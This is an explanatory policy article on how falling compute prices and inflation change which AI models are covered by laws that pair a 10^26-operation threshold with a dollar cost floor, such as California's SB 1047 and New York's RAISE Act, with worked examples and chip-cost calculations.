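# How falling compute prices and inflation change what a fixed dollar threshold in AI law covers

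## Laws that pair a compute threshold with a dollar floor

Several American laws and bills on advanced AI apply only to models made with more than a certain amount of computation, usually 10^26 operations. Computation is a crude measure of what a model can do, but a developer can estimate it before training begins, when nobody can test the model yet.

Two state bills combined a compute threshold with a condition that the computation cost more than $100 million. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to a rewrite that removed the dollar condition.

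A compute threshold refers to the same number of operations in any year, but the amount of computation that $100 million buys depends on chip prices, cloud rental prices and the general price level. A law that also sets a dollar floor can therefore cover different models over time even if its text stays the same.

### Operations, training runs and the two-part test

A modern AI model consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by having computers pass data through the model, measure how far its output is from the desired output, adjust the weights slightly and repeat. Each multiplication or addition is one operation. Most are floating-point operations (FLOP), which use numbers in the computer's version of scientific notation. A training run is the whole process, from the initial weights to a finished model.

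A chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and 20,000 such chips working together would need about 58 days. The legal threshold is a total number of operations, not a speed. Policy documents mix up FLOP, the abbreviation for operations, with FLOPS, which often means operations per second. In its June analysis of SB 1047, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated that the most advanced models of the day had used roughly a tenth of 10^26 operations, so the threshold was aimed at the next generation.

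A two-part test covers a model only if its training passes both a compute threshold and a minimum cost, called the cost floor. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the computation costs $90 million. The model is well over the compute threshold, but the law doesn't cover it because the cost is below the floor. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations for $150 million isn't covered either, because it passes the cost floor but not the compute threshold.

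### The wording of SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to what it called a "covered model". In the final text, which AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) preserves in an unofficial copy, that meant a model whose training took computing power "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations", and then came the floor: "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars". The cost was to come from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". The bill left the sum to the company, since the cost that counted was the one "reasonably assessed by the developer". (A smaller floor applied to fine-tuned versions of covered models.)

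Nearly every phrase in that definition matters for how the floor behaves over time.

The cost is partly hypothetical because it is calculated from market prices. A company that trained on its own chips, or that had a large discount from a cloud partner, would still have had to price the run at the going rental rate. In principle, two companies that started identical runs on the same day should have calculated the same cost, whatever they actually paid.

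The bill used prices at the start of training, so later price changes would not have affected whether it covered a run. If a run started in January and would have cost $105 million at that month's prices, a collapse in prices by June would not have exempted it. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, by thezvi, reproduces an earlier wording of the amendment, which had the developer make the assessment "at the time of training". That is vaguer, since training can last months. The later wording also fits the rest of the bill better. The developer needed to know whether the bill applied before the first operation of a covered run, because by then it had to have cybersecurity protections, the ability to shut the model down and a written safety protocol in place.

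The average price is the least clearly defined part of the test. The bill's definitions don't specify a price index, a list of cloud providers, or which chip to price. They also don't say whether to use the on-demand hourly rate or the much lower rate that can come with a long contract. These choices hardly matter for a run that would cost $400 million, but for a run near the threshold, a developer could probably have defended more than one cost estimate.

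SB 1047 had no dollar floor when the Senate Judiciary Committee analysed it for an April 2024 hearing (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*, 2024). It covered any model above 10^26 operations, and any model that could be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal* reports that critics worried many models would soon pass 10^26 and that the performance clause would eventually cover small ones. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, then amended it to remove that clause and add the $100 million floor. "I want this to be light touch," he said, as quoted in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*.

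From 2027 a state body, the Government Operations Agency, could have replaced the 10^26 threshold with another figure by regulation. It could not have changed the $100 million floor, which would have moved only with an annual inflation adjustment or a new act of the legislature. If prices fell until 10^26 operations cost $100 million or less, the agency could therefore have narrowed the law but not widened it. Suppose 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million. A run of 10^25 operations would then cost about $10 million, so lowering the compute threshold to 10^25 would bring in no new models, because they would all fall below the dollar floor. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would exempt many models that had been covered.

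The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that lawmakers might have to update the dollar floor themselves if training with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and models of that size proved broadly capable of critical harm.

### The wording of the 2025 RAISE Act

After the California veto, state bills on frontier AI shifted towards transparency and away from liability, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described in a comparison of bills from California, New York and Michigan. New York's bill nevertheless kept SB 1047's way of deciding which models to cover. In the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a "frontier model" is one whose training used more than 10^26 "computational operations" and had a "compute cost" above $100 million. (Models distilled from a frontier model, meaning smaller ones that learn from its output,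 had a lower floor of their own.)

New York defines "compute cost" more tightly than California does, as "the cost incurred to pay for compute used in the final training run". The developer calculates it from "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" at the start of training. As in California, the developer makes the assessment and must do so reasonably.

The word "published" seems to rule out privately negotiated rates, so a developer could not have cited a private discount as evidence of the market price. The reference to the United States excludes cheaper computing abroad. Both exclusions tend to raise the figure that a developer has to compare with $100 million. The phrase "final training run" lowers that figure by excluding earlier experiments, failed attempts and smaller trial models, which can add a good deal to what a developer spends.

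In the definition, "cost incurred" suggests money the developer actually spent, while the rest of the sentence requires a calculation at market prices. The calculation rule is more specific and presumably prevails, but a developer that used its own data centre for a training run near the dollar threshold could have disputed that.

The act's duties applied to any "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on compute for such models. A company that trained its frontier model from scratch automatically met the spending test, because a single qualifying run already cost more than $100 million. Large developers had to publish a safety protocol before deploying a frontier model and report safety incidents within 72 hours. They also could not deploy a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

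The RAISE Act of June 2025 had no inflation clause and gave no agency the power to change its compute threshold. The dollar floor and the compute threshold would both have stayed the same until the legislature voted again. This makes the act the clearest example of a fixed dollar floor in frontier AI legislation passed by any American legislature.

### Where the laws stand in late 2026

Two legislatures passed the two-part test, but it does not appear to be in force anywhere. The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois keep the 10^26 figure but apply their dollar test to the company instead of the training run. So does the main federal bill in the House of Representatives.

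| Law or bill | Money test | What the money test measures | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over $100 million | One training run, at market cloud prices | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act as passed in June 2025, New York | Over $100 million | The final training run, at published US cloud prices | Replaced in March 2026 |
| SB 53, California | Over $500 million a year | Company revenue | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
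| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Over $500 million a year | Company revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Over $500 million a year | Company revenue | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, federal | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over 36 months | Company revenue and company spending | Introduced in 2026 |

The amended version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* treats any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations as a frontier model, whatever it cost. The two-part test excluded models that cost too little. In the amended version, a developer's revenue determines only which duties apply. Developers with revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Smaller developers must still publish a basic transparency report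 for each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents.

The amended act also specifies that its total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The 2025 text counted only the cost of the "final training run", and it is unclear whether that would have included a long stretch of reinforcement learning after the main run.

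On a literal reading, New York's two-part test was in effect for eight days before the state replaced it. Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). The act's last clause made it effective on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026. She signed the amended version on March 27, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and that version repealed the old definitions and moved the effective date to 2027.

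That is an inference from the clauses and the dates, and the record is a little unclear. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), also says the act entered into force on March 19, but it lists the amended duties and the revenue test under that date. The eight days probably didn't matter to anyone, because the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) had been explaining the act to developers using the revenue test since January 2.

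The engrossed text of Illinois SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no training-cost test in its definitions. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, and Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes the same $500 million revenue threshold in the signed act. Many of the act's substantive duties do not begin until 2028.

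Legislators still draft dollar tests based on spending. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, lists compute cost alongside revenue among the thresholds that American bills use. The federal FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in 2026, has a different kind of spending test. Under the House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a "large frontier developer" must have trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations and pass both company-level tests in the table.

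The bill counts what a company actually paid or incurred for AI development, including training, security and evaluation, so nobody has to estimate a market price for cloud computing. The dollar threshold is far larger than $100 million and covers three years of work. But a company would still have to meet both the dollar threshold and a compute threshold to be covered, and cheaper computation would let it do more before reaching the dollar amount. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have to review the thresholds at least every two years, considering factors including inflation, hardware efficiency and training costs. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

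## How falling prices turn a dollar floor into a rising compute threshold

A cost floor looks like a separate test from a compute threshold, but a little algebra turns it into a second compute threshold. Let F be the floor in dollars, p the price per operation on the day training starts, and N the number of operations in the run. The computation costs p × N dollars. The run passes the floor when p × N is more than F, which is the same as saying that N is more than F/p. Call that amount C:

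C = F/p

C, the compute equivalent of the dollar floor, is the number of operations that the floor buys at current prices. A two-part test covers a run only if its number of operations, N, is above both 10^26 and C, so the threshold that applies is the larger of the two.

While computing is expensive, C is below 10^26 and the floor makes no difference, because every run above 10^26 operations costs more than F. As p falls, C rises. On the crossing date, C reaches 10^26 and the cost of a run that size has fallen to F. After that, the dollar figure alone determines what the law covers. Runs above 10^26 but no larger than C form the exempt range, because they pass the compute test but do not cost more than F.

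(This assumes one price per operation for everybody. In practice the price varies with the chip and with how well the developer uses it, so C differs somewhat from run to run. F can move as well: SB 1047 would have raised its floor with inflation, which increases C further.)

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Suppose a run of 10^26 operations costs $200 million in year 0, prices halve every two years, and the floor stays at $100 million. That is $2 per 10^18 operations in year 0, so $100 million buys 5 × 10^25 operations.

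| Year | Cost of a 10^26 run | Operations that $100 million buys (C) | Threshold that applies | Exempt range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $200 million | 5 × 10^25 | 10^26 | None |
| 2 | $100 million | 10^26 | 10^26 | None |
| 4 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 |
| 6 | $25 million | 4 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 10^26 to 4 × 10^26 |

Prices halve in the first two years, but the law still covers the same sizes of run. After that, the effective compute threshold doubles every time prices halve, so someone who checked only in year 2 could miss the floor's effect. In year 6, a developer can train a model with 3.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly four times the figure in the statute, for $97.5 million, and the law doesn't apply.

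The starting cost affects only when the threshold begins to rise. If the run had cost $400 million in year 0, the threshold would have started rising in year 4 instead of year 2, and would then have risen at the same rate.

### Early warnings about SB 1047

In June 2024, the month Senator Wiener added the floor, thezvi wrote, "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead. Long live the $100 million." thezvi expected a run of 10^26 operations to cost less than $100 million by the end of the year, and added in the same post that a developer near the threshold would now need to know the market price of computing to know where the threshold was.

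It also argued that the amendment had reversed how the bill's coverage would change over time. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of performance with less computing, so the performance clause that Wiener removed would have covered smaller and smaller runs. With the floor, the exempt models get stronger because $100 million buys more operations and developers get more out of each one.

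The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) reached a similar view in a July analysis for businesses. It estimated that a 10^26 run cost about $100 million, so the two halves of the test set roughly the same threshold at the time. It called the training cost the key figure to watch and expected $100 million to buy more computing over time. If its rough estimate was right, SB 1047 was already at year 2 of the worked example while legislators were still debating it. There would have been no initial period in which falling prices left the threshold unchanged, and the threshold could have begun to rise before the bill took effect.

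By August, thezvi was "very confident" in *Guide to SB 1047* that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, but more tentative about the bill's separate test for fine-tuned models, which paired 3 × 10^25 operations with a $10 million floor. The arithmetic supports that difference, because a fine-tuning run of 3 × 10^25 operations costs $10 million only when a run of 10^26 costs about $33 million, a third of the price at which the main floor starts to matter. In the worked example, the main floor starts to matter in year 2 and the fine-tuning floor a little after year 5.

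### "And" versus "or"

A run has to pass both tests, so the threshold can never fall below 10^26 but can rise above it without limit. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* prints the "AND" between the tests in capitals. If the law joined them with "or", a run would need to pass only one, and the threshold would be the smaller of 10^26 and C, so it could never rise above 10^26. In the worked example, it would be 5 × 10^25 in year 0 and 10^26 from year 2 onward. Falling prices would still narrow the law a little at the start, as runs below 10^26 stopped costing over $100 million.

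*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends an "or" rule, under which cost and compute each trigger duties independently, for other reasons, mainly to prevent gaming. A developer can lower a project's cost by using machine-generated data, which is cheap but takes a lot of computing, or lower its compute by using human-written data, which is expensive but takes no computing. Under an "and" rule, falling below either threshold would be enough to escape the duties.

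That trick works only under a broad measure of cost. SB 1047 and New York's 2025 RAISE Act counted only the price of the computing, so what a developer paid people to write would not have counted. Under those definitions the cost is p × N, so only a change in the price p can change how much compute a given cost covers.

Casper and colleagues also want each test to catch developers that the other misses because of error or fraud. For example, a developer that buys services from an outside provider may not know how many operations those services used, but the invoice is easy to audit. An "and" rule loses this protection, because a developer can fall outside it by understating either figure.

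The drawback of "or" is that the law keeps covering runs of 10^26 operations as they get cheaper. By year 6 of the worked example, a company that spends just over $25 million on a run would have the same duties as a company that spends $1 billion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives this as a reason to add a cost test, because a fixed compute threshold covers more developers as computing gets cheaper, and a dollar floor like SB 1047's can keep the law's scope appropriate. On that view, the floor is partly meant to make the compute threshold rise.

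Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that cheaper computing can be an argument for a higher threshold, since more small developers would otherwise face the rules and regulators would have more of them to oversee. But they point out that a lower price doesn't change what a given amount of computing can produce. A regulator who raises the threshold for this reason accepts more risk. In the worked example, a run of 2 × 10^26 operations costs $400 million in year 0 and $100 million in year 4. The law covers the run only in year 0, although the year 4 model would probably be more capable because algorithms would have improved.

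### The price on the day training starts

C rises because the law prices each run at the rates that apply when the run begins. If the statute had instead fixed the price per operation at its year 0 level, the floor would have stayed at 5 × 10^25 operations and would never have exempted a run above 10^26.

If the law values each run at current prices, it can treat identical runs differently. A run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $150 million in year 2, so the law covers it. A developer who repeats the run in year 4 with the same data and code pays $75 million, so the law doesn't cover the repeat.

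The older model stays covered in year 4. Under AGORA's copy of SB 1047, its developer would still have needed an annual audit, as well as an annual compliance statement for as long as the model remained available. A competitor could spend $95 million training a larger model, using 1.9 × 10^26 operations, and have neither duty.

The rule also gives developers just above the threshold a reason to delay training. If a run would cost $105 million today and prices halve every two years, waiting a little over seven weeks would lower the cost to $100 million. Developers may still decide not to wait, since seven weeks is a long time to hold back a new model.

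Falling prices would also have changed parts of SB 1047 other than the definition of a covered model. Companies that operated large computing clusters would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, and that amount would have grown as prices fell. The maximum civil penalty for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10 percent of the cost of the training computation, at market prices from the time of training. For a run of 4 × 10^26 operations, that is $40 million if the training took place in year 2 of the worked example and $20 million if it took place in year 4.

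### Why changing the compute figure can have no effect

Let T be the compute figure that California's Government Operations Agency could have set from 2027. The threshold that applies is the larger of T and C. If T is below C, lowering it has no effect, and raising it has none until T passes C. In year 6 of the worked example, the agency could triple T to 3 × 10^26 without exempting any more runs, because the dollar floor already exempts every run up to 4 × 10^26.

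Even before the crossing date, the agency can lower the threshold only so far. In year 0 it can lower it to 5 × 10^25, but going any lower has no effect because the dollar floor then sets the effective threshold. By year 2, lowering the threshold at all has no effect.

This would have defeated one of the purposes of the agency's power. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed that power with two possibilities in mind: models of 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and testing them all might overwhelm the regulator once far larger models existed. The agency could then have raised the threshold, and a large enough increase would have worked.

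The committee also thought that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, which would call for a lower compute threshold. But at Foley & Lardner's estimate of costs that summer, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have covered no additional models.

The agency might also have struggled to learn about models in the exempt range. AGORA's copy of the bill lists the factors the agency had to consider when setting the threshold, starting with the computing power used to train "covered models" that seemed reasonably likely to cause critical harm. Models in the exempt range were not covered models, so their developers would have had no duty to arrange audits or report incidents. The agency would have had to rely on other sources for information about them, such as submissions from academics and companies.

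Heim and Koessler describe two ways to keep a compute threshold up to date. A law can set a fixed figure for a regulator to revise, or a figure that moves by rule, for example one that is always a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far. They add that regulators should be able to correct a moving threshold too. SB 1047 combined both methods, probably unintentionally. The agency could revise the compute figure but could not correct C, which moved automatically with market prices.

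### When prices rise

Prices can also rise, as cloud rental prices did in 2026. When p rises, C falls and the exempt range shrinks. Suppose prices in the worked example double between year 6 and year 8. C would drop from 4 × 10^26 back to 2 × 10^26. A run of 3 × 10^26 operations, which cost $75 million and was exempt in year 6, would cost $150 million in year 8, and the law would cover it. Models that developers began training at the lower price would stay exempt.

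A rise in compute prices can restore the law's original scope but can't widen it beyond that. If prices returned to their year 0 level, C would fall to 5 × 10^25, but the threshold that applied would fall only to 10^26, because the compute test would again be the stricter one.

The cost of a 10^26 run may also cross $100 million more than once. If it moved above and below that figure for a year or two, the dollar floor would exclude a run slightly above 10^26 if it began in some months but not in others.

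Rising prices could also unexpectedly bring a developer under the law, even if it planned well ahead. Suppose a company decides in year 6 to train a model with 3.5 × 10^26 operations. It expects the computation to cost $87.5 million and assumes that the law won't apply. If market prices rise by 20 percent before training starts, the cost for legal purposes becomes $105 million. Under SB 1047, the company would have had to meet the bill's pre-training requirements at short notice, even if a long-term contract let it keep paying the old price.

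## What inflation does, with and without indexing

General inflation, the rise in prices across the whole economy, makes $100 million worth a little less every year. On its own, this would slowly bring smaller training runs under a law with a fixed cost floor. Suppose a run of 1.5 × 10^26 operations costs $90 million and is exempt. If compute prices rose 3 percent a year along with everything else, the same run would cost just over $101 million four years later, and the law would cover it. Falling compute prices have the opposite effect, exempting larger and larger runs.

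Indexing raises a dollar amount in a law each year in line with a published price index, which cancels inflation's effect. An indexed floor would reach about $112.6 million after those four years, so the run would stay exempt. Indexing therefore widens the exempt range, as falling compute prices do.

An inflation clause keeps a law's coverage steady only if compute prices rise at the same rate as the index. The table shows how C, the compute equivalent of the floor, changes over one year if general inflation is 3 percent.

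| Compute prices, in the dollars of the day | C with an unindexed floor | C with an indexed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Fall 31 percent | Rises 45 percent | Rises 49 percent |
| Stay the same | Stays the same | Rises 3 percent |
| Rise 3 percent, in line with inflation | Falls 3 percent | Stays the same |
| Rise 20 percent | Falls 17 percent | Falls 14 percent |

The indexed floor exempts more computing than the unindexed one in every row. (The difference matters only once C is above 10^26.)

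### The inflation clause in SB 1047

SB 1047 had an indexing clause. In AGORA's copy of the final text, the dollar amount "shall be adjusted annually for inflation to the nearest one hundred dollars", starting on January 1, 2026. Each adjustment is based on the change in California's annual consumer price index for all urban consumers over the year ending the previous December 31.

Because of the veto, nobody ever made the adjustment, but the arithmetic is easy. In the California Department of Industrial Relations' *California Consumer Price Index (1955-2026)* (2026), the annual average is 341.951 for 2024 and 352.508 for 2025, a rise of 3.1 percent. The floor for 2026 would have been:

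$100,000,000 × 352.508 / 341.951 = $103,087,284

That rounds to $103,087,300. The word "annual" suggests using yearly averages, but a developer could perhaps have argued for the December-to-December change, which would have put the floor at $103,208,900, about $120,000 higher.

The 2027 floor depends on the average for all of 2026, which won't be available until January. In February, April and June, California prices were on average 3.3 percent higher than in the same months of 2025. If that holds for the full year, the 2027 floor would be about $106.5 million. Later figures for Los Angeles, one of the areas in the state index, don't suggest a sharp slowdown. Prices there were 3.4 percent higher in July than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index, Los Angeles area* (2026). The bureau also reported a rise of 0.6 percent in October alone. Full-year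 inflation of 3.0 percent would give a floor of $106.2 million, and 3.6 percent would give $106.8 million.

If California's SB 1047 and New York's unindexed act of June 2025 had both been in force in January 2027, only New York's would have covered a run of more than 10^26 operations priced at $103 million.

The clause takes effect on January 1, but statisticians publish December's prices only in January, so a developer that started a run costing about $103 million in the first days of 2026 would not yet have known the exact floor. The index can also have gaps. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Important Notice Regarding the Publication of the California Consumer Price Index* (2025) explains that the federal government shutdown prevented October 2025 prices from being collected. The department still published an annual figure for 2025, so the formula would have worked.

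The clause also does not specify what happens if prices fall. In the annual California figures since 1955, the average has fallen only once, by 0.3 percent in 2009. Read literally, the clause would have lowered a $100 million floor to about $99.7 million.

The inflation clause refers to "the dollar amount" in the definition of a covered model, although the final definition has two: $100 million for new models and $10 million for fine-tuned ones. The wording is probably left over from an earlier draft, because the text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed in June 2024 has the same clause but no dollar minimum in its fine-tuning test. The final bill also repeats the $10 million figure in its definition of a covered model derivative, which has no inflation clause, so the two figures could have ended up different.

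None of this would have mattered much, because two careful developers' estimates of the same run's cost could easily have differed by millions of dollars, far more than the $100 precision of the rounding rule.

### Nominal and real growth

A nominal figure is in the dollars of the day, and a real figure is adjusted for general inflation. Published estimates of how fast computing gets cheaper come in both forms. Nominal estimates fit a threshold that stays fixed in dollars, while real estimates fit one that is indexed to inflation.

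Let A be the amount of computing that one dollar of the day buys, and let L be the general price level, set to 1 in some base year. A base-year dollar had the purchasing power that L dollars have today, so in real terms it corresponds to A × L of computing. Over one year, A grows by a factor of (1 + nominal growth) and L by a factor of (1 + inflation). Therefore:

(1 + real growth) = (1 + nominal growth) × (1 + inflation)

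Correcting for inflation raises the growth rate of price-performance, although it lowers the growth rate of wages. The effects differ because price-performance is an amount of computing per dollar, with dollars in the denominator, while a wage is a number of dollars per hour.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the chip performance a dollar buys has grown by about 45 percent a year since 2023 before adjusting for inflation, and 49 percent after. Together, these figures imply inflation of about 2.8 percent a year (1.49 / 1.45 ≈ 1.028). The estimate uses purchase prices for chips, while the laws used cloud rental prices, which can move differently.

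With an unindexed floor, the dollar amount stays the same and C grows at the nominal rate, 45 percent a year. With an indexed floor, the dollar amount also grows by 2.8 percent a year, which brings the growth of C up to the real rate, 49 percent. Over five years:

Unindexed: 1.45^5 = 6.4

Indexed: 1.49^5 = 7.3

If C started at exactly 10^26 operations, after five years the unindexed law would exempt runs of up to 6.4 × 10^26. The indexed law, with its floor then at about $114.6 million, would exempt runs of up to 7.3 × 10^26. A run of 7 × 10^26 operations would therefore be covered by the unindexed law but exempt under the indexed one. Falling compute prices account for most of the increase under both laws, and the unindexed threshold would reach 7.3 × 10^26 between four and five months later.

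The uncertainty about chips is much larger than the effect of indexing. Epoch AI gives a 90 percent confidence interval of 36 to 66 percent for the real growth rate. Over five years, C with an indexed floor would grow by a factor of 4.7 at the bottom of that range and 12.6 at the top.

For a floor that stays at $100 million, the 45 percent rate already accounts for inflation, because it is based on nominal compute prices. Subtracting inflation from that rate to allow for the shrinking dollar counts inflation twice and understates the drift. Using the 49 percent rate overstates the drift, because that rate assumes a floor that keeps its real value. Cost estimates in constant dollars also have to be converted to nominal dollars before they are compared with a figure in a statute.

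Indexed floors match real growth exactly only if the law and the estimate use the same index. Epoch AI adjusted its figures with the consumer price index, apparently the national one, while SB 1047 used California's. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Consumer Price Index* (2026) puts 2025 inflation at 3.1 percent for California and 2.6 percent for the country. If California's rate continued, C would grow about 7.5 times in five years instead of 7.3.

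### Higher inflation

The effect of indexing might look small only because inflation of 2.8 percent is fairly mild. The next table shows the effect at three other inflation rates, assuming in each case that a nominal dollar buys 45 percent more computing each year.

| Inflation per year | Indexed floor after five years | Growth in C over five years, unindexed | Growth in C over five years, indexed |
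|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $110.4 million | 6.4 times | 7.1 times |
| 5 percent | $127.6 million | 6.4 times | 8.2 times |
| 8 percent | $146.9 million | 6.4 times | 9.4 times |

The unindexed column stays the same because the floor and the nominal price of computing don't change. At 8 percent inflation, the effect of indexing is no longer trivial, since it raises the threshold by 47 percent. But a little over a year of falling compute prices would have the same effect.

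High inflation would probably affect compute prices as well, through wages, electricity and construction. At the other extreme, computing could keep getting cheaper by the same 49 percent a year in real terms, whatever inflation was. With an indexed floor, C would then grow 7.3 times in five years at all three inflation rates. With an unindexed floor, it would grow 6.7 times at 2 percent inflation, 5.8 times at 5 percent and 5.0 times at 8 percent. The proportional gap between the indexed and unindexed thresholds is the same as in the table, but here higher inflation widens it by slowing the unindexed threshold's growth rather than by speeding up the indexed one's.

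California has had inflation like this. According to the California Department of Industrial Relations, the state's annual average consumer price index rose 7.3 percent in 2022, and its fastest five-year rise since 1955 was 64 percent, between 1976 and 1981. Five years like those would raise an indexed floor from $100 million to $164 million. With compute prices on the same nominal path as before, C would grow by a factor of 10.5 instead of 6.4, and falling compute prices would still account for most of that growth.

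Inflation matters more when chips improve slowly. Epoch AI found that price-performance, adjusted for inflation, grew by 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, before a new generation of chips took over most spending. With inflation near 3 percent, nominal growth would have been about 3 percent. At those rates, indexing would cause roughly half of the growth in the compute an indexed threshold buys. If nominal compute prices stopped falling, indexing would cause all of that growth.

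### What a consumer price index measures

Consumer prices and the price of training compute are largely unrelated. The University of San Francisco's *Inflation Report* (2026) quotes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' definition of the consumer price index, which covers what urban consumers typically buy, such as food, housing, clothing, transport and medical care. Renting 20,000 chips for two months to train an AI model is not a typical consumer purchase. California's index is a weighted average for the Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Riverside metropolitan areas. Housing rents in those areas affect the index directly, but the hourly price of an AI chip does not.

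The two kinds of price have also moved in opposite directions over any long period. American consumer prices rose 22.0 percent in five years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer prices up 22.0 percent over 5 years ending October 2026* (2026). If chip price-performance grew 45 percent a year, the dollar price of a fixed amount of chip performance would fall 84 percent in five years. An index of compute prices would therefore have lowered the floor in most years, whereas SB 1047's index raised it.

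In a letter to Senator Wiener opposing the bill, the startup advocacy group Engine (2024) wrote that "inflation and improvements in compute will not move together." It expected computing to get cheaper and worried that regulators would respond by changing the thresholds, perhaps downward, until the law covered more companies. The premise was right, but the worry doesn't apply well to the dollar floor, because regulators could not change it and cheaper computing would have exempted more runs.

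Wiener explained the floor in terms of company size. At the June hearing on the bill, he told the committee that "it's $100 million and it goes up by inflation" and that the bill was "not about regulating startups" (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2024). The legal blog Inside Global Tech also described the dollar test as a way to exclude models developed by small companies.

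A consumer index is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Suppose a startup spends $95 million on a training run and has the same budget in real terms two years later. At 3 percent annual inflation, that budget would be $100.8 million. An unindexed law could then start to cover the startup even though it was no richer, while an indexed law would still exempt it. SB 1047 used the same formula for the $500 million of damage that counted as a critical harm. The formula fits even better there, because a consumer index is at least a rough guide to the general value of money.

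But the same real budget buys more computing over time. At the growth rate Epoch AI estimates, the startup could train a model with 7.3 times as many operations for the same real cost five years later, and the indexed floor would still exempt it.

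## What a run of 10^26 operations costs

Cloud companies rent out AI chips by the hour, so anyone pricing a run under SB 1047 or New York's 2025 act first has to convert operations into hours. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. The calculation takes two steps:

chip-hours = operations / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = chip-hours × hourly price

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed the training run achieves. The 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour.

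The H100, an NVIDIA chip that many developers have used for training, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit arithmetic. At 40 percent utilisation it performs about 1.42 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would take nearly five months. If each chip rented for $2 an hour, the run would cost $140 million.

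The table repeats the calculation for 8-bit arithmetic and for the B200, a chip from NVIDIA's following generation, again at 40 percent utilisation. The break-even price is the hourly price at which the run costs $100 million.

| Chip | Number format | Peak speed, operations per second | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Break-even price per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16-bit (BF16) | 0.99 × 10^15 | 70 million | $1.42 |
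| H100 | 8-bit (FP8) | 1.98 × 10^15 | 35 million | $2.85 |
| B200 | 16-bit (BF16) | 2.25 × 10^15 | 31 million | $3.24 |
| B200 | 8-bit (FP8) | 4.5 × 10^15 | 15 million | $6.48 |

A run of 10^26 operations passes a $100 million cost floor if its chips rent for more than the break-even price. That price, in dollars per chip-hour, is 3.6 times the speed each chip sustains, in units of 10^15 operations a second. A B200 at 40 percent of its 16-bit peak sustains 0.9 of those units, so its break-even price is $3.24 an hour.

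At $2 an hour, the H100 in the example costs $1.40 per 10^18 operations, so C, the compute equivalent of the floor, is 7.1 × 10^25 operations.

A chip that rents for more can still be cheaper to train on. The B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 in both formats, so at equal utilisation a run costs less on B200s if they rent for less than about 2.3 times the H100's price.

### Sparse and dense speeds

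The peak speeds in the table are half of NVIDIA's headline figures. On its product page, NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in 16-bit and 3,958 trillion in 8-bit. Those figures assume sparsity, a feature that lets the chip skip work when some of a model's weights are zero in a regular pattern. Large training runs generally don't use it. When NVIDIA (2022) announced the H100, it gave preliminary speeds with sparsity and without it (dense), and the sparse speeds were double the dense ones.

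NVIDIA's B200 datasheet (2026) lists 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit and 9 × 10^15 in 8-bit, with a note that dense speeds are half as high. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* gives the same dense speeds as the table.

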